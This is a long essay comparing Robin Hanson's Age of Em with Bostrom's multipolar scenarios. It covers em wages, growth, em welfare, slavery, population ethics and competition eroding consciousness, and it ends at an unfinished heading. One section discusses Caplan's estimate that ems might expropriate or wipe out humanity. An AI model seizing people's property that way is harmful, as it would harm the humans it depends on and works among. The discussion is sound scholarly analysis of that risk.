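# Robin Hanson's Age of Em and Nick Bostrom's Multipolar Scenarios Compared

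## What do Hanson and Bostrom each predict?

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer, so that the model responds much as the original person would. The technology does not yet exist for human brains. If it worked and computers were cheap enough, anyone with spare hardware could duplicate a skilled worker in minutes. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the society that would follow in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, covered similar ground in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about advanced AI in general. His 2004 paper, "The Future of Human Evolution", had already discussed where competition in such a society might lead. The two agree on most of the economics but disagree about whether the result would be any good and how long it would last.

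Hanson calls an emulated mind an "em". In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, he defines an em as the result of scanning a particular brain, recording its cell features and connections, and building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. He says you could talk with a good enough em and persuade it to do useful jobs. It would also remember the life of the person it came from.

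Bostrom calls a scenario multipolar if no single agent takes over the world, as Katja Grace puts it in *Superintelligence 17* (2015), her notes for a reading group on his book. The alternative is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which could be a government, an AI or a stable alliance. Hanson and Bostrom both also use an idea from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall to near subsistence. A society where this has happened is in a Malthusian condition. Subsistence means food and shelter for a human, and power, cooling and rent on the hardware it runs on for an em.

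### Why cheap copying pushes wages down

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeping job pays $60,000 a year, and an em that does it as well as a person costs $3,000 a year to run at human speed. The first em on the market might ask for $55,000 and keep $52,000 after paying its running costs. That surplus attracts more copies of the same em, which have the same training and track record and can charge much less while still earning well above their costs. Employers keep adding copies as long as one more brings in more than $3,000 a year, but each addition lowers the value of an extra hour of bookkeeping. The wage stops falling near $3,000, because below that an em cannot pay for its own hardware. The human bookkeeper now faces the same wage, which is too low for a human to live on.

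Hanson assumes here that enough ems will be willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that they will not have organized to avoid competing with each other (quoted in Bryan Caplan's Econlib post, 2016). The first assumption is easy to satisfy. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) describes Google filling a thousand programming jobs by copying one excellent, hard-working programmer a thousand times, no matter how many others would have refused. The second is more fragile. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying and keep wages up, but he thinks this would take a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

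Human populations have escaped the Malthusian trap for two centuries because children take a long time to raise and rich parents choose to have few of them. Neither limit applies to software. Caplan, who attacks much of the book, concedes this point. He calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but says it would finally hold for minds that can be copied.

Hanson uses "subsistence" a little loosely. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand humans have become ems and a thousand useful mind tweaks are available. (A mind tweak is a small change to an em's mind, like the effect of a psychiatric drug.) In the invented case, that allows a wage of up to $12,000. Most premiums for talent disappear too, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a janitor, and firms respond by hiring more lawyers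 and fewer janitors. In *Variations*, the chapter on how the em era would change over time, Hanson expects em wages to keep falling along with the price of computing.

Bostrom predicts the same wage but assumes less about technology. In Grace's summary, his conditions are cheap substitutes for human labor, a rapid introduction, little regulation and strong protection of property. Human pay then drops to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to live. The substitute can be an em or an AI designed from scratch. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) explores the possibility of wages this low for AI without brain scanning.

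Grace contrasts this with the view of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects machines always to complement human labor. He predicts that people who work well with machines will get very rich and employ everyone else as coaches, persuaders and personal servants. Grace replies that once a machine can do everything a human can, it is hard to imagine a human earning more than the machine costs to run. This seems broadly right, so Cowen's jobs would survive only where customers insist on a human and will pay extra for one.

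In Hanson's book, wages make up a rising share of world income, while in Bostrom's, capital, including AI, receives all of it. This apparent conflict seems to come from how they classify digital workers. Hanson treats an em as a worker who earns a wage and pays nearly all of it to the hardware's owners, whereas Bostrom counts digital workers as capital.

### Bostrom's argument about a shared fund

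Bostrom argues that paying everyone a dividend would fail as a remedy for low wages if new minds could draw on the fund as soon as someone created them. Automation would make the world enormously rich, so a common fund could at first support every mind in comfort, whatever the labor market did. But the population would grow until resources ran short, because the kinds of mind that reproduce most would make up more and more of the total.

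To use invented numbers, suppose the economy doubles in 30 days and the number of copies doubles every 3. After 30 days, income has doubled once and the population has grown 1,024-fold, so income per head has fallen 512-fold. A dividend of a million dollars a year has shrunk to under $2,000, too little to rent the $3,000 em. In practice, income per head would stop falling slightly earlier, when a share of the fund no longer covered the hardware for one more copy.

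Restraint by most minds does not help much. If a million minds never copy themselves, but one mind and all its copies each make a new copy every 3 days, its descendants will outnumber all the others in 60 days. Bostrom thinks the same selection would eventually affect biological humans too, though much more slowly than software.

He allows an exception where parents must endow their own offspring, because a mind that copies itself recklessly then dilutes only its own holdings. A participant in the discussion under Grace's next set of notes, *Superintelligence 18* (2015), proposed a version of this in which a person and all their copies form one "citizen unit" that receives a single basic income and must support every copy it makes. Another participant objected that units choosing to make many copies would end up containing most of the population. Most minds could then be poor even if every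 unit that limited its copying stayed rich.

The exception also helps wages less than dividends. An em that earns its own $3,000 needs no endowment to stay running, so employers could keep filling jobs with copies unless the law forced a parent to give each copy substantial capital. Evasion is also a problem because, as Hanson warns about limits on fertility, sloppy limits select for those who can get around them.

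### Hanson's baseline

Hanson calls his scenario a baseline. He assumes cheap ems, competitive markets and light regulation, then uses standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to work out what would follow. He does not claim much certainty and expects the real future to be stranger.

In Hanson's scenario, many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few tall, hot, densely packed cities. Computer hardware takes up about half of each city's volume, and pipes for cooling and transport take up the rest. Most ems work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in virtual reality. Nearly all ems descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs.

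Ems are also fast. Hanson puts the typical em at about 1,000 times human speed, give or take a factor of four. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, so at 1,000 times human speed the bookkeeper from the example costs $3 million a year and does a thousand years of bookkeeping in that time. Speed is a large part of why the cities are so dense. At this speed, signal delays become annoying over short distances, and Hanson calculates that ems need to be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Travel to other planets is out of the question because it would take far too long.

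At any moment most ems are spurs, short-lived copies that do one task, often about an hour of work, and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody keeps what the spur learned. The argument about the quality of em lives is partly about whether ending a spur amounts to a death.

In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles roughly every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. The typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed and experiences a month as some 83 years, so this growth feels much slower to it than a 15-year doubling feels to industrial-era humans. The whole era lasts perhaps one or two years by an ordinary clock. Hanson describes this as several millennia of subjective time, the time an em experiences. At exactly 1,000 times human speed it would be one or two millennia, so several millennia would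 require speeds toward the faster end of his range.

### Can an economy double every month?

His first argument for that figure is based on how fast machines can make more machines. Hanson estimates that factories and machine shops today take one to three months to produce a mass of equipment like their own. He also points to 3D printers that can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. Today's economies grow much more slowly than this because factories cannot make skilled workers. In an em economy they can, because a new worker is a new computer running a copied mind.

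The second argument extrapolates from history. Hanson estimates that the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 1,000 years, and industrial output about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 250 with farming and about 67 with industry. If the next era brings a similar speedup, output will double every 22 to 82 days. Hanson's own range in the chapter on growth is faster, at one week to one month, though a month falls within both ranges. He admits that the pattern rests on a few poorly understood data points and calls it a weak clue.

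In his Econlib review (2016), Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that real growth runs into hundreds of bottlenecks. Any one of zoning, a shortage of some natural resource, or a regulator protecting an incumbent could stop it. If ems were bad at any crucial task, everyone would have to wait for slow biological humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate.

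Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016) that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry, which obstacles delayed but did not prevent. He also thinks the reward for overcoming such obstacles would be huge, since the first city or nation to do so might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered in a second Econlib post (2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He put the odds of it at one in a million even if ems arrive, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would side with him.

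Hanson's reply rebuts the claim that growth can never jump, but it gives much weaker support for a doubling time as short as a month. The factory argument is also incomplete, because a machine shop that duplicates its equipment in one to three months buys steel, chips and electricity from an economy that doesn't duplicate itself that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a later estimate, tries to fill that gap with US input-output data, which record what each industry buys from every other. Assuming full automation and no other improvement in technology, it estimates that the economy would double in about a year, or about two years if people consume a moderate part of the output. It lists Hanson's own 2001 work on machine intelligence among the estimates that agree.

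Doubling once a year is far faster growth than Caplan would believe and roughly twelve times slower than Hanson's baseline. Better technology could shorten the doubling time somewhat, but for now a year looks easier to defend than a month. The slower rate would change the length of the era more than its character. Hanson estimates that the age of em would last a year or two because he assumes an era runs for about ten doublings, so at one doubling a year it would last about a decade. Slower growth doesn't weaken the wage argument, which depends on copies multiplying faster than the demand for their work, because it makes that condition easier to meet.

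### What happens to biological humans

Humans cannot earn a living in either author's scenario, so they depend on what they own. Hanson is fairly optimistic. Humans start out owning everything the em economy grows from, and he expects them to live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. Their share of the world's wealth falls while the total rises fast. If $10,000 kept pace with an economy that doubled monthly, it would be worth about $41 million after a year. Human investments would grow more slowly than that because their share is shrinking, but they could still grow a great deal.

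In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that humans are "collectively" rich, which does not mean that every person is. A person with no savings or pension gets nothing from a boom in asset prices. Hanson's advice to diversify out of wages before the em era starts is sound, but of little use to people who have nothing to invest. Bostrom says explicitly that humans who own capital become very wealthy, while the others depend on charity or redistribution.

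Caplan thinks Hanson, if anything, understates how strong humans' economic position would be. He objects to calling people "marginalized" when they own the economy, and he expects ems to remain property and humans to hold all the wealth permanently. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* (2016), Hanson still expects the human share to decline slowly.

Bostrom also describes a much bleaker outcome. On page 166 of *Superintelligence*, he suggests that most people could end up as "idle rentiers" who barely get by on what they have saved. Few of them could afford that world's anti-aging medicine or virtual reality. Grace doubts this because, by Bostrom's own account, humans should do well if they have some capital, keep most of it from thieves and clever operators, and do not multiply too much. The risk of failing any of these conditions does not seem large to her.

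Much of the difference comes from timescale. Bostrom describes a Malthusian state after the transition, when the human population has had time to catch up with human wealth. Hanson's era lasts only a year or two, which is too short for population growth to reduce wealth per person by much. Both descriptions could be true of the same world at different times.

Theft is the more urgent worry. Hanson argues that ems would hesitate to rob or kill humans because both would rely on the same legal and financial institutions, and because retired ems, who like humans would be slow and live on savings, could be treated the same way. Caplan replies that millennia of em history would pass in one human year, so even if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he puts the chance in a human year at around 40%.

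With a constant and independent risk of 0.5% per generation, the chance of at least one expropriation in *n* generations is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches Caplan's 40% after about 100 generations. At the typical em speed, a clock year contains 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years, so the chance is about 18% in one year and 33% over a two-year era. Generations might also be much longer, since Hanson has ems working for a century or more of subjective time. With ten generations per clock year, the one-year risk drops to 5%. Caplan's figure is correct for 25-year generations if a clock year holds 2,500 subjective years, which is within Hanson's range but well above his central estimate. Even then, 40% does not support the claim in Caplan's second post that humans are "likely" to be wiped out one year in.

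The 0.5% is Caplan's own illustration, and nobody has evidence for it. At a tenth of that rate, the 18% becomes 2%. The risk also might not stay constant, since institutions that have protected property for thirty generations may be more stable than new ones, or closer to a revolution. But the structure of the argument holds, because human property has to survive dozens of em generations to last a single year, and few human institutions have lasted dozens of generations. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what happens to humans after the first year or two. Caplan himself does not expect ems to take humans' property, because he thinks employers would pick such docile people to copy that ems would never be a serious threat.

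### How far ahead each of them looks

Hanson limits himself to one early era and to minds that are still recognizably human. He assumes that brains are too complex to redesign beyond a few tweaks, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. The second assumption looked contestable in 2016 and looks weaker now. It matters because whether ems or other AI come first affects how long competition lasts. The Bayesian Investor review of *The Age of Em* (2016) criticizes the book as too conservative to tackle later eras, when more unusual minds may dominate. The description is accurate, but Hanson chose the restriction deliberately, because standard social science is about humans and applies poorly to anything very different.

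Bostrom's chapter covers designed AI as well as ems. It also covers competition in the long run, when he fears that the minds doing the work might not be conscious. Hanson spends a few pages on the very distant future, where he again expects living standards near subsistence unless a government covering the whole universe controls reproduction. He says there that he is not claiming our very distant descendants will have human-like minds. So when Hanson writes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em", he is talking about a period of a year or two, and most of what Bostrom fears would come after it.

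## Would an em's working life be worth living?

Hanson's main argument about em welfare is that a mind on a computer can be poor without the hunger, cold, dirt and disease that poverty usually brings. In a passage from the book that Caplan's Econlib review quotes, he lists hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime and sudden unexpected death among the things poor ems need not suffer. He expects automation to leave them jobs that are at least modestly challenging. Because nearly every em is poor, poverty also hurts their status less than it would in a rich country. They get very good entertainment in their time off, and those who can no longer compete for work could retire comfortably for as long as they like.

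Ems could live in luxury cheaply because their surroundings would be virtual. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a commenter whom another participant called "Robin", presumably Hanson, wrote that an em's body and surroundings would look very luxurious to us. Others replied that pleasant surroundings can only make someone so happy, and that ems who let the scenery distract them would lose out to ems who didn't. He agreed that the scenery must not distract too much but didn't see why that would rule out luxury.

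Hanson also reminds readers that nearly all humans lived on subsistence incomes until a few hundred years ago and that a billion still do. Caplan answers that no middle-class American parent would be comforted to hear this about their own child. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says he meant it as something to bear in mind, which is different from telling people not to worry. The history does support the narrower claim that a subsistence wage alone can't make a life not worth living, since few people believe that almost everyone born before 1800 would have been better off never existing.

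The rest of the case is that firms will mostly copy people who like to work. Alexander doubts that a life of almost nothing but work has much value. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that most of the people we admire are workaholics, and that Alexander himself writes long essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist. Hanson also expects ems to still take breaks and let their minds wander, because both help people work well. But he presents himself as an expert on what would happen if ems came first, and claims "less expertise" on how valuable the result would be.

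Caplan does not think Hanson is as neutral as that. In his second post, he complains that Hanson routinely presents the age of em favorably but, when challenged, says he is only describing it. Caplan also thinks Hanson quietly assumes that ems are as human as we are. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he estimates that only about 2% of the book deals with biological humans, when a truly agnostic author would have given them half. Hanson replies that very little happens to humans in a year or two. That explains the page count reasonably well, but it does not show that ems feel anything, and their comfort matters only if they do.

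### Workers who accept the terms

Bostrom asks in *Superintelligence* whether these workers would be slaves or employees, but he doubts that the answer matters much. A free worker at subsistence spends the whole wage on upkeep, and a slave's owner pays for the same upkeep, so neither worker has anything left over. If regulation pushed wages higher, investors would do best by copying what Bostrom calls "voluntary slaves", workers who volunteer for subsistence pay or hand any surplus back to their owner.

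The commenter, presumably Hanson, called the part about donations fanciful, since a worker near subsistence has almost nothing to donate. He thought the real question was whether people would agree to make copies that will earn low wages. If many would, employers hardly need to select for that willingness. This correction is fair, but it barely changes the situation of Bostrom's workers. A bigger gap is that Bostrom's argument covers only income. Unlike a slave, a free worker on a subsistence wage can still leave a cruel employer.

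Many ems might also live for only one subjective day, because an employer can erase a tired em at the end of the day and start again from a saved copy that has just slept. This wouldn't work for a novelist, who needs to remember the book from one day to the next, but a shop assistant may only need to remember things for twenty minutes. Employers would train a few ems with coaches for years, then make millions of copies of the best ones. Each copy would wake up remembering a good holiday, a night's sleep and a rousing speech. It would not worry much about ending that evening, because employers would have selected for ems that don't.

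Bostrom discusses whether ems would be happy in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of his book that the blog Qualia Computing reprinted in 2017. He starts with surveys in which people around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and report more good feelings than bad ones (about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1). He puts little weight on these surveys because owners could adjust an em's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so ems would feel whatever made them most productive.

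Nobody knows which state of mind would make ems most productive. Bostrom thinks it perfectly possible that joyful eagerness is best for most jobs, in which case the em economy "could be quite paradisiacal". But humans may be cheerful partly because cheerfulness once showed others that a person was healthy and well liked, and an em might have no use for such a signal. An anxious worker fixated on avoiding mistakes might do better. Bostrom imagines someone running on a steep treadmill with no break until their death 49 years later. He does not predict this outcome, but says we can't rule it out.

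He leaves the question open, but recommends keeping some way to intervene if things go badly and a way out for ems whose lives have become worse than not existing. In an endnote he adds that even if ems were always content, the arrangement could still be morally objectionable on other grounds.

For the era Hanson describes, his evidence about productive humans seems better than Bostrom allows. Early ems are human minds with a few tweaks, and humans who do difficult work well are not usually miserable. But most of those humans can quit, which weakens the comparison, and the evidence gets weaker still as owners learn to change ems' moods directly.

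### One holiday and a thousand working days

In *Book Review*, Alexander describes a cheaper way to keep workers cheerful. A "trunk" em goes on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes 1,000 copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, yet 1,000 of the 1,001 minds running at any moment are at work. If an em costs $3,000 a year to run, the copies cost about $8,200 a day and keeping the trunk em on holiday adds about $8.

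After 1,000 days, the trunk has had 1,000 days off and its copies have done a million days of work. No copy has ever worked for more than a day, so any of them could truthfully describe its life as almost all leisure. An interviewer who asked every em about its life would get a very favorable picture of this economy.

The result is very different if welfare is counted by the moments that minds actually live. Suppose a day of holiday is worth +10. A barely unpleasant working day, at −0.01, is enough to cancel it, because there are a thousand working days for each holiday. If a working day is worth +1, work supplies 1,000 of the daily total of 1,010. The holiday then matters mainly if remembering it makes the copies enjoy their work more, which it might, since people would rather start a shift rested than exhausted.

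Only one day of leisure took place, even if each copy really is the person who went on holiday and the leisure therefore belongs to all of them. Making another thousand copies that remember it does not create more leisure.

Alexander also mentions an em that runs a thousand times faster during its time off, so that it lives through a week's vacation and is back at work in about ten minutes. The em really experiences this leisure, but the week costs as much in hardware as a week at normal speed. A competitive employer can pay for one holiday and give a thousand workers the memory of it, and will be tempted to do so.

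### Does ending a copy harm it?

Hanson expects ems to be fairly relaxed about deleting the copies, even though it looks like mass killing. As Alexander explains the idea, an em with a thousand other copies might see going to sleep and not waking up as handing its life back to another version of itself. It would lose a day's memories, like a person who went to a party and forgot it. Not every em has to agree, because those who do will volunteer for short tasks and the others will fall behind economically.

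This prediction about attitudes is plausible, and the attitude has some moral weight because it spares the em fear. But the em's calm is weak evidence about whether ending the copy harms it, since employers would select calm workers whether or not their calm was justified.

Consent has a similar problem. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion noted that some egoists would agree to almost anything for their copies because they do not identify with them. Their consent does little to protect the copies, who are egoists too and may be horrified to find that they are the ones about to end.

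How much a spur loses when it ends depends on why death is bad. If death is bad because it ends a life's plans and relationships, an hour-long spur loses little, since the original carries them on. If death is bad because it deprives a particular mind of more good experiences, the spur loses as much as anyone would. The total amount of experience may not change, since the hardware immediately runs another copy. Someone who cares only about that total would see no loss, but many people would.

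### Would ems be slaves?

Caplan first objected to Hanson's cheerful account by arguing that an em's creators could threaten it with hunger, pain and death. Hanson argues in his book that employers rarely use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't work well in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, and that Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany used pain freely because their slaves couldn't quit. He also asked why anyone would copy normal people when they could copy the most "robot-like" ones, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

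Hanson answered that he had never claimed ems would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He argued that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work, and that ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates that way. On docility, he noted that men in the US, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognizably human.

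In his second post, Caplan pointed out that research on motivation is mostly about people who can leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. This is only one case, and other factors were involved, including stolen American designs, so it's hard to tell how much fear contributed.

His more interesting argument is that punishment becomes more efficient when an owner has a thousand copies of the same worker, because the owner then knows exactly what that worker can do. An owner who doesn't know what slaves can do will set quotas badly and wastefully punish people who did their best.

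Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 claims, or 63%, and traced six of the 12 to Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like. Caplan expected ems to have no real personality and never disagree with each other. Hanson asked him to name any highly productive workers who fit that description.

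Caplan had told Hanson to read the economics of slavery, and Hanson reported his findings in *The Future of Slavery*. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights that can be combined in different ways. An owner with full control, as in a mine or on a galley, dictates each action and enforces it with pain. Slaves under mixed control, which was more common for domestic slaves and complex jobs, decide many details and keep some income. Debt leaves people mostly free as long as they pay. Hanson thinks full control suits simple work that is easy to watch, whereas most em jobs are complex and depend on motivation. Debt would give investors most of what slavery could. He also found that docility goes with neuroticism, which tends to make workers less productive.

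Hanson concedes that monitoring would be easier and escape harder in an em world. He also concedes that if the law allowed slavery and owners enslaved just one productive em, its copies could fill every job where slavery pays.

Hanson also makes historical mistakes. He put slaves at about 10% of the population of the US South, which Bradley Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), corrected to at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. The higher figures show how far slavery can spread in a market economy where it is legal and profitable.

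In a July 2016 clarification, Caplan explained more fully why he expects "a large majority" of ems to be effectively slaves with little human personality. He argues that most people will not see ems as human, so the law will not protect them. Humans will decide which brains to copy and will choose docile ones. They can test a few dozen copies under extreme threats to learn how much the worker can do, then demand as much from all the other copies under threat of "horrible pain". As the economy grows, treating ems well will get more expensive, so their owners will face no pressure to treat them better.

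Peter McCluskey, a reader, raised a good objection to the claim that owners would know so much. A human who checks on ordinary ems once a day does so only about once every three years of the ems' time. Em managers would have to do the supervising, and they would probably sympathize with other ems.

Hanson replied the next day in *Caplan Debate Status* that the earliest scans destroy the brain, so the first people scanned either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. This helps explain how the era might start without slavery, but it's weaker evidence about what happens after centuries of em history. Hanson thought the real disagreement was over whether competition tends to turn workers into docile slaves unless strong moral feelings prevent it.

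Caplan answered in *Robin's Turing Test* that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters. He added that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. This undercuts his earlier argument about pain, because owners would seldom need to torture workers chosen for docility. Such workers start to resemble Bostrom's voluntary slaves.

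Hanson is more convincing about what makes skilled people productive, but Caplan makes a strong point about law, because nothing in the economics guarantees that ems would have rights. This doesn't trouble Caplan, who thinks ems would not be conscious and would feel no more than paper in a shredder. But if his economics is right and ems can feel, the future he predicts would be horrifying.

### Many poor lives or fewer rich ones?

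Hanson asks people who dislike the em world to look at it closely before they reject it. In *On Disowning Descendants*, he compares them to parents thinking of disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. Such parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is a core value or just an opinion they picked up. Foragers despised farmers, and farmers despised industrial life, yet we would advise both to study their descendants before disowning them. If someone studies the ems and still wants to disown them, Hanson "cannot confidently say" that this person is wrong.

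This is a reasonable request, but ems are unusual witnesses to the value of their own lives, because employers chose them for their willingness to live this way. The comparison with parents is also imperfect, because a disowned child already exists and can be hurt, while no ems would exist to be abandoned if people prevented the em era.

Hanson later extended the argument to AI in general. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes a 2023 article in which he calls future AIs "literally our descendants" and says natural selection favors instincts to support them. The post rejects this as a basic confusion, because selection favors helping descendants who carry one's genes, and an AI carries none. Neither does an em, though it at least has a particular person's memories and character.

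Hanson seems to think that people who never get to exist lose something. In *On Disowning Descendants*, he says one point in the new era's favor is that it might contain "far more creatures who consider their lives worth living". The commenter who is presumably Hanson described limits on population growth as abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for "the not-yet-existing".

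Whether he is right depends on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The figures here are invented, and zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| World | Lives | Welfare per life | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10 billion | 50 | 500 billion | 50 |
| Ems only | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion | 1 |
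| Humans and ems | 1.01 trillion | 50 or 1 | 1.5 trillion | about 1.5 |

The em world is twice as good as the human one on the total view, but fifty times worse on the average view. The total view implies that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of excellent ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". A compromise is to count a life as adding value only if its welfare is above some minimum. With these numbers, any minimum above about 0.5 makes the human world better.

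The last row is closest to Hanson's scenario, in which humans are still around and mostly comfortable. Adding the ems has not made any human worse off, and every em has a life slightly worth living, yet the average has fallen from 50 to 1.5. It seems odd to call that a disaster, which counts against the average view. The total view is much easier to defend here than when ems replace humans.

Speed makes the numbers more extreme if welfare depends on years of experience. A trillion ems running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a quadrillion years in one clock year. At a welfare of 1 per year of experience, their total welfare would equal that of 10 billion humans living at 50 per year for 2,000 years. On the total view, an em era that lasts a year or two could therefore matter more than most of recorded history.

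All of this assumes that an em's life has a value of +1. If the average working day were slightly bad and the value were −1, the total for the ems would be minus a trillion, and every extra copy would make it worse. Bostrom questions whether ems would be happy at work, and therefore whether the value is above zero.

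## Would competition remove consciousness and the other things people value?

Ems could be happy or unhappy at work only if they could feel something. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considered whether competition might eventually leave nobody who feels anything. He was arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced minds, language and reason and will probably continue in a good direction. His first objection is that past progress may have been luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would be on the remaining planets and would see a long record of progress. His second objection is that even a reliable trend can end.

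He then describes two ways things could go wrong. He "will not claim that this is what will happen", and he wants the reader to stay agnostic because he thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition leads there by default.

### Outsourcing a mind piece by piece

The first scenario begins with ems, which Bostrom calls uploads, making many copies of themselves. Neuroscience improves until engineers can isolate parts of a mind, such as its ability to do arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An em can then rent an arithmetic module whenever it does its accounts, and it no longer needs its own. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan its goals and run its affairs. Ems who insist on doing these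 things themselves cost more to run for the same output, and over time they lose out.

Bostrom's argument that competition could remove consciousness assumes that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind are not the most efficient way to organize thinking. He admits that they might be. A math module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit an executive module, in which case standard parts would work badly. As background, he cites Ronald Coase's classic paper on a similar question in economics, why companies do some work in-house instead of buying it from outsiders. His answer to the objection is that human minds may be efficient only given the limits of neurons, and that copying modules and linking them at high bandwidth would remove those limits. This is a good reason to doubt that human-like minds would survive, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't.

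The scenario also requires that whatever remains is unconscious. Bostrom compares what remains to corporations and nation states, which contain conscious people but which we don't usually think of as conscious themselves. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because modules that exchange signals as quickly as the parts of a brain do might be more like a brain than a company. Bostrom accepts that the value of such a system could depend on exactly how it is built.

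Bostrom repeated the idea in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). The passage describes a rich, very advanced society with "nobody there to benefit", which Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children". The 2014 version doesn't have to start with ems. As Grace summarizes it in *Superintelligence 18*, artificial minds of any kind might end up without consciousness or valuable experiences if these are not the most effective way to earn wages.

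Bostrom fears a world without "the right kind of machines", meaning conscious ones whose welfare matters. He does not object to machines replacing humans as such, and in 2004 he wrote that running a mind on silicon instead of neurons seems to make no fundamental moral difference. A planet of contented ems would therefore not be the "Disneyland without children" he warns about.

### All work and no play

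In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing left to enjoy. He lists humor, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport among the things that give human life much of its meaning. We enjoy them because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom supposes that these dispositions would no longer be an advantage, and that the fittest mind would do repetitive work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

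The leisure people have today is poor evidence that competition would preserve what they value. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Hardly anyone does, because our desires evolved in different conditions and have not adapted to modern ones. But this lag can't fully explain play, since people in the Pleistocene also did things with no obvious use.

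Some of those things probably worked as costly signals. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit peacock can afford, so it is hard to fake, and a joke or a poem may advertise a quick mind in the same way. If future minds also need to prove their qualities to one another, art and play might survive for that reason. Bostrom has three answers:

- Many displays in nature are for attracting mates, and ems reproduce by copying.
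- Advanced minds could have an auditor inspect them directly, much as a lender today relies on bank statements more than on a Rolex.
- A costly signal need not be worth anything in itself. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest held ceremonies at which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth, and gang violence can be a signal too.

The point about auditors seems strongest for ems. An employer hiring the thousandth copy of a lawyer already has records of the other 999 and learns nothing from the lawyer's taste in music. The point about mates leaves more room for hope, because people also show off to allies and rivals, and ems would still have both. Bostrom says only that the hope is hard to rule out but too weak to support much confidence.

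### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. They could lose to more efficient competitors who take their resources until they die out. They could also lose if they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever, but he thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they did, because their competitors would use up space, matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives.

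Suppose that eudaemonic agents initially own all wealth, which is worth 100. Unconscious competitors then help the economy grow to 100,000, and the eudaemonic share falls to 1%. That share is worth 1,000, ten times what the eudaemonic agents started with. If they would never have got past 100 alone, the competitors have left them better off. Bostrom accepts this possibility and gives the example of property-owning robots that feel nothing but increase total wealth. But if the eudaemonic agents would eventually have reached 100,000 by themselves, they have lost 99% of what they could have had, even though none of them ever became poorer.

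Alexander is less troubled by this sort of loss. In *Book Review*, he suggests that an economy without conscious thought could be morally neutral, while humans live off their investments in "weird Amish-style enclaves". He ranks that only slightly below a future with a superintelligent AI on our side. He differs from Bostrom more on population ethics than on economics, since someone who sees no loss in people never existing has little reason to regret a galaxy of unconscious factories.

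### Are ems conscious to begin with?

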